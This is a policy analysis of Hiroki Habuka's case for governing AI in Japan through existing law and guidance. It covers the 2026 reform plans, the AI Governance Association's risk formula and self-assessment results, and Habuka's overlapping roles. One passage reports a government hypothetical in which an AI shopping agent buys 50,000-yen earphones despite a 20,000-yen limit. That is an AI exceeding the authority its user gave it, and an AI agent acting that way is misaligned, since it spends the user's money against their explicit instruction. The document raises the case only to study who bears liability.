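Habuka argues that existing laws apply to AI because it amplifies old risks more than it creates new ones. He considers statutes too slow to prescribe good practice and expects companies to follow guidance instead. If companies cause harm, he argues, regulators and courts can act under ordinary law.

Habuka supports the claim about old risks by pointing out that AI, like earlier tools, works by statistics and probability. This argument applies well enough to biased lending or a leak of personal data, but a law written for a smaller risk may not handle a larger one. At the March 2025 event, he mentioned that generative AI had made it easier to obtain information about weapons of mass destruction and to create computer viruses. A law that punishes the attacker in such cases does little to make the developer take precautions.

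The Kyoto project makes a better version of the argument in a paper it submitted to the IPA. It contends that AI has exposed existing faults in regulation, and that governments should reform the rules generally, whether or not AI is involved. The project accepts that current law has gaps and disputes only that an AI statute is the way to fill them. General reform would take much more work than relying on Japan's existing laws.

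The argument from speed is sound for detailed technical rules, but it doesn't rule out binding law. A statute can set a broad duty, attach a penalty and leave the details to standards, which is roughly what METI's agile governance reports proposed. In February 2023, Habuka pointed out that the countries drafting binding laws had left the details open.

He told Allen that Japanese firms follow guidance and are if anything "too compliant", so a new regulation might frighten them off AI altogether. He may be right about large Japanese firms, but his own remarks about start-ups show that companies also need money and staff to comply, and foreign developers may be less willing to follow guidance.

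Liability is the weakest step, because Japan needs to know whom to pursue if it is going to wait for harm before it enforces anything. Habuka acknowledged in 2023 that a victim of AI would often struggle to show who had been negligent, because the output is unpredictable and its cause hard to trace. Japan's Product Liability Act makes claims easier, but only for tangible objects, so it could cover a robot but not the program running it. By October 2025 the government had revised 98 per cent of the rules it had singled out for requiring paper documents, visual inspections or staff on site, but Habuka noted that nobody had yet said which AI systems were good enough to replace an inspector, and it was still unclear who would be liable if one of those systems failed.

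Japan Up Close (2024) raised another objection, that Japan could face "regulatory isolation" if it stayed lenient while others legislated. Habuka's 2025 papers in effect answer this, without naming it, by showing that the United States and Europe were becoming more lenient too. A more common criticism is that the AI Promotion Act lacks enforcement powers. NBR's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* describes "hands-off" as a misunderstanding of Japan's system, and Habuka would similarly reply that a company that breaks privacy, copyright or safety law with AI still faces the penalties in those laws. That reply covers only conduct that another law forbids, so it doesn't address a company that has merely failed to protect its model against misuse.

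### The 2026 reform plans

The government has since turned to that case. On 22 October 2026, a new council on AI and digital reform held its first meeting. The government will consider fines for AI operators that neglect safeguards against cyberattacks or defy its investigations and orders, according to *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진* (정, 2026), which cites the newspaper *Yomiuri*. The Cabinet Office draft of 11 November added safety duties for highly capable AI.

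The new plan's fines for defying an investigation would fix a flaw in the cycle Habuka described, because the government can't learn much from a company that is free to refuse its questions. In February 2025, he had worried that cooperative companies would suffer while uncooperative ones would not, but his remedy was to treat the cooperative ones gently.

Fines for neglecting safeguards are a bigger departure. They would punish a company for what it failed to do before any harm occurred. A year earlier, Habuka had used this feature to distinguish the EU's approach from Japan's. The fines also make it harder to dismiss the 2024 proposals as an exception, because the government has returned to binding rules within two years.

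All of this is consistent with agile governance, since METI's reports always included sanctions and Habuka expected the government to amend its rules as it learned. But if laws without penalties and laws with them both count as agile governance, the model offers little guidance on when a country should move from one to the other. It would be firmer if it specified in advance what evidence justifies binding rules, such as a number of serious incidents or a level of capability, but Habuka's CSIS papers don't specify this.

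日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026) reports on an expert panel discussing liability for AI, which first met on 24 November. Its 12 members include George Shishido, vice chair of the METI study group for which Habuka wrote. Officials gave the panel an example in which a shopper tells an AI agent to buy earphones for no more than 20,000 yen, and it orders a pair costing 50,000. If a human assistant did this, the Civil Code could hold the shopper to the contract, provided the shop had good reason to believe the assistant was authorised. An AI can't hold legal rights or duties, so it isn't clear that the rule applies.

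In their paper, the officials say that AI agents may create situations unlike those current law was typically written for, and that the government should discuss these situations without waiting for particular services to appear. They don't say who pays for the earphones. The panel will continue its work on liability into 2027, and a wider set of reforms is due around June.

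## Company, industry association and government advice

Habuka also runs a company, Smart Governance Inc., and is one of three representative directors of the AI Governance Association (AIGA), a Japanese association of companies that use, supply or develop AI. A representative director has legal power to act for the association. His World Economic Forum biography also describes him as an "expert advisor to the government" but does not name a government body.

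### Smart Governance and the law firm

KPMG's *いま企業に求められているAIガバナンスとは* (2024) lists Habuka as chief executive of Smart Governance as of October 2024. According to his World Economic Forum biography, he consults for "leading companies" on putting digital governance into practice. The biography doesn't name the companies or specify whether he does this work through Smart Governance, though he presumably does.

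In the KPMG piece, a conversation with two partners from KPMG's Japanese firms, Habuka advises companies to start using AI early and to add controls as their uses get riskier. If staff only use a popular AI service for routine work, a few rules and a manual from the legal department are usually enough. A company that builds a model on its own data has to consider copyright and whether customers will accept how it uses their data. If a vendor builds the model, the contract should settle who owns it and who is responsible when something goes wrong. A system that deals with customers needs the most work, including technical checks on its answers and a way to transfer customers to a human.

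Habuka believes companies differ most in whether the people who build AI help manage its risks. Traditionally, an administrative department writes the rules and everyone else follows them, but those who write rules for AI need to know what the technology can't do.

He also advises against making staff get approval before they build anything. If the procedure is tedious, they may decide that their project is too small to need approval and go ahead without telling anyone. He would let them build freely as long as they report it. He cited research on aircraft accidents, which he said had found that punishing violations did little to reduce accidents, while reporting every incident and sharing and praising good practice cut them dramatically. He thought the same approach would work for both companies and public regulation of AI.

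The comparison fits a company better than a country. Managers who let staff experiment can still cancel a project, and aviation authorities that are lenient towards people who report mistakes can still ground an airline. Japan's current AI law gives the government no comparable power over a developer. METI's reports on agile governance paired leniency with heavy fines.

Habuka probably no longer practises at Mori Hamada & Matsumoto. CSIS lists the firm among his past employers, and according to KPMG's biography, he moved to Smart Governance after working at the firm, the Financial Services Agency and METI. The firm's profile of him still gives a fax number but mentions neither Smart Governance nor AIGA. The profile may be out of date, or he may have kept a looser tie to the firm, as the heading "Researcher" on another version suggests. He is still a lawyer; AIGA listed this among his titles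 in December 2025.

### The AI Governance Association

AIGA incorporated in October 2024 with 67 corporate members and had 126 by November 2025. The members include banks, insurers, telecoms companies, manufacturers and global technology firms. AIGA's secretary-general, Hiroaki Sakuma, describes its work in *AIガバナンスをめぐる経営・実務の現状と課題* (佐久間, 2025), slides dated 23 December 2025.

Habuka's fellow representative directors are Kojin Oshiba, a co-founder of the AI security company Robust Intelligence who now works at Cisco, and Masashi Namatame, a senior executive at the insurer Tokio Marine. The other directors include executives from Recruit, KDDI and Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group, and a partner at the audit firm Tohmatsu. AIGA calls itself a forum for everyone with a stake in AI. But nobody on its board represents consumers or workers, which is normal for an industry association but limits whom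 AIGA can claim to speak for.

Four working groups handle the practice of AI governance, targets for members, policy proposals, and certification and standards. Members are expected to try to meet targets on matters such as privacy, copyright, fairness and explaining their AI to outsiders. One of the association's basic policies is to put agile governance into practice.

AIGA wants companies to use more AI as well as to control it better. Sakuma cites government figures from 2025 in which 55.2 per cent of Japanese companies used generative AI for some of their work, against 90.6 per cent in the United States and 95.8 per cent in China. AIGA therefore tells executives to weigh the risk of using AI against the cost of falling behind, and offers a formula for doing so:

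Risk-adjusted return = (after-tax operating profit − expected loss from AI) ÷ (capital invested + cost of extra controls)

The expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. In a hypothetical example, a company invests 100 million yen in an AI system that earns 15 million a year after tax, with a 20 per cent chance each year of an error costing 60 million. The expected loss is 12 million a year, which leaves a return of 3 per cent. If the company spends another 20 million on controls that cut the chance of an error to 5 per cent, the expected loss falls to 3 million and the return rises to 10 per cent of the 120 million invested.

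AIGA separates risks to the business from risks to society, such as discrimination by a faulty system, but it's unclear whether the formula should count losses to society. A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on protecting other people, which is why the METI study group wanted strict liability.

AIGA has made policy submissions since April 2024, before its incorporation. By December 2025 it had three broad aims:

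- Boards should treat the use and governance of AI as their own responsibility, and there should be objective standards for judging how well a company does it. Sakuma cites a 2025 report from the Bank of Japan's research institute, which concluded that directors' existing duty to set up internal controls includes controls on AI.
- Companies should agree on what to disclose about their AI.
- A public framework should keep assessing new risks and opportunities, with AIGA as one of the places where this happens.

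The first two would bring AI into ordinary corporate governance, the field of Habuka's division at the Financial Services Agency.

### What members report about themselves

AIGA's main practical product is a self-assessment tool, the AI Governance Navi. Version 1.1 has 36 items in five areas: written rules and processes (6 items), training and awareness (5), organisation (5), measures against particular risks (10), and transparency and accountability (10). Companies score themselves, compare their results with other members', and can see which items correspond to the government's AI guidelines for business.

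In September 2025, 37 companies took part, and their average score was 2.50. Sakuma's slides don't explain the scale, so the average means little by itself, but the differences between items are informative.

| Area | Further along | Less developed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Rules for using AI | Updating them as technology and law change |
| Training | Teaching staff the rules | Defining the skills that AI governance needs |
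| Organisation | Naming who is responsible | Procedures for incidents specific to AI |
| Particular risks | Personal data and copyright | Technical defences against misuse and attack |
| Transparency | | Outside checks, and governance across the supply chain |

Most of these companies had adapted their existing controls to AI but were weaker at the continuing checks and revisions that agile governance calls for. One company said it assessed risks only while planning a system and before switching it on, and was still considering how to check it regularly afterwards.

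This matters more as companies give AI more autonomy. All 37 companies used generative AI, and nine used it in at least one way that sent its output to people outside the company without a human checking it first.

The results probably make Japanese companies look better than they are. The participants had chosen to join an AI governance association, fewer than a third of its November members took part, and they assessed themselves. If even this group struggled with continuous monitoring, other companies are unlikely to be doing better. The real test of the tool would be whether companies with high scores have fewer accidents, which it can't show.

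### Which parts of government he advises

The clearest recent example of Habuka's advice to government is his set of slides for the civil service panel in August 2026. They are evidence of advice on one occasion, and don't by themselves make him a member of the panel. He is not on the published membership lists of five bodies that have shaped, or are now shaping, Japan's AI rules:

- the study group of 2024 whose interim report led to the AI Promotion Act
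- the government's AI strategy expert panel, as listed in 2025
- the digital and AI working group of the regulatory reform council, in a Cabinet Office list of 7 November 2025
- the council on AI and digital reform, whose ten expert members appear in 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明* (2026)
- the seven-member working group now reviewing the AI Promotion Act, which George Shishido chairs, according to 日本時事新聞.

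It is less clear whether Habuka sits on the expert panel that first met on 24 November 2026. Five of its 12 members also sit on the AI and digital reform council, so he could only be one of the other seven. 日本時事新聞 describes the members as legal scholars, lawyers and heads of AI companies, which would fit Habuka, but names only Shishido and the civil law scholar Emiko Maruyama.

AIGA has its own access to government. In slides, Sakuma advertises its "strong connections" with the Liberal Democratic Party, ministries, Japan's AI Safety Institute and foreign governments. Sakuma was also AIGA's representative on the communications ministry's AI governance study group when the ministry listed its members on 7 August 2026. Unlike the METI study group that Habuka served, that group includes an officer of the consumer organisation Shufuren.

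The Forum's phrase probably means that officials consult him, since he doesn't sit on most of the bodies drafting the rules. Some of his views have supporters on those bodies anyway. At the reform council's October meeting, Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University said that other countries were watching Japan's combination of guidelines and existing law, and proposed reviewing the law sector by sector. Habuka has argued for much the same approach.

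### How the roles differ and where they meet

日本時事新聞 reports that binding rules in the draft changes to the AI Promotion Act would cover only specified risks from highly capable systems, and that the first duties would fall on companies that provide such AI as a service. Existing law and guidelines would cover everything else, including most of what users do.

A researcher could simply conclude that the draft is right or wrong. A consultant would help a client work out whether the draft covered them and how to respond, usually in confidence. AIGA's directors would have a harder job, because its members include developers who might face the new duties and users who mostly would not. They would need a position that both groups could accept, which might be weaker than the one Habuka would take as a scholar. A government adviser would also have to consider people who don't belong to an association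 or hire a consultant.

One person can do all this honestly, and combining the roles has practical advantages. A researcher who works with companies learns which rules they ignore, and an association can collect evidence, such as the Navi results, that a university would struggle to get. The combination is also fairly common in Japan. Sakuma, for example, worked on AI and data policy at METI, then moved to the consultancy Bain and to Robust Intelligence. Sakuma now works for AIGA and advises a Cabinet Secretariat office on rules for using data.

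The main risk for readers is counting the same opinion several times. Agile governance appears in METI's reports, Habuka's CSIS papers, and AIGA's basic policies and advice to executives. Habuka contributed to the reports and papers and helps lead AIGA, so agreement among these sources is not independent evidence that agile governance works.

His public biographies differ in which of his roles they list. CSIS lists his company and AIGA posts alongside his research, and the World Economic Forum mentions his consulting and government advice as well. KPMG's biography lists Smart Governance but leaves out AIGA and Kyoto University. None of the three names his clients or explains how he keeps the roles separate.

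### Roles as last confirmed

The dates below are those of the latest dated evidence for each role, and he may have held it for longer.

| Role | Last confirmed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, Smart Governance | 23 December 2025 | Sakuma |
| Representative director, AIGA | 23 December 2025 | Sakuma |
| Project professor, Kyoto University | 23 December 2025 | Sakuma |
| Lawyer qualified in Japan | 23 December 2025 | Sakuma |
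| Non-resident fellow, CSIS | 9 October 2025 (latest item on an undated profile) | CSIS |
| Contributor to a government panel on the civil service | August 2026 | Habuka's slides |
| Visiting associate professor, University of Tokyo | 2024 | Mori Hamada & Matsumoto |
| Adjunct lecturer, University of Tsukuba | 2024 | Mori Hamada & Matsumoto |
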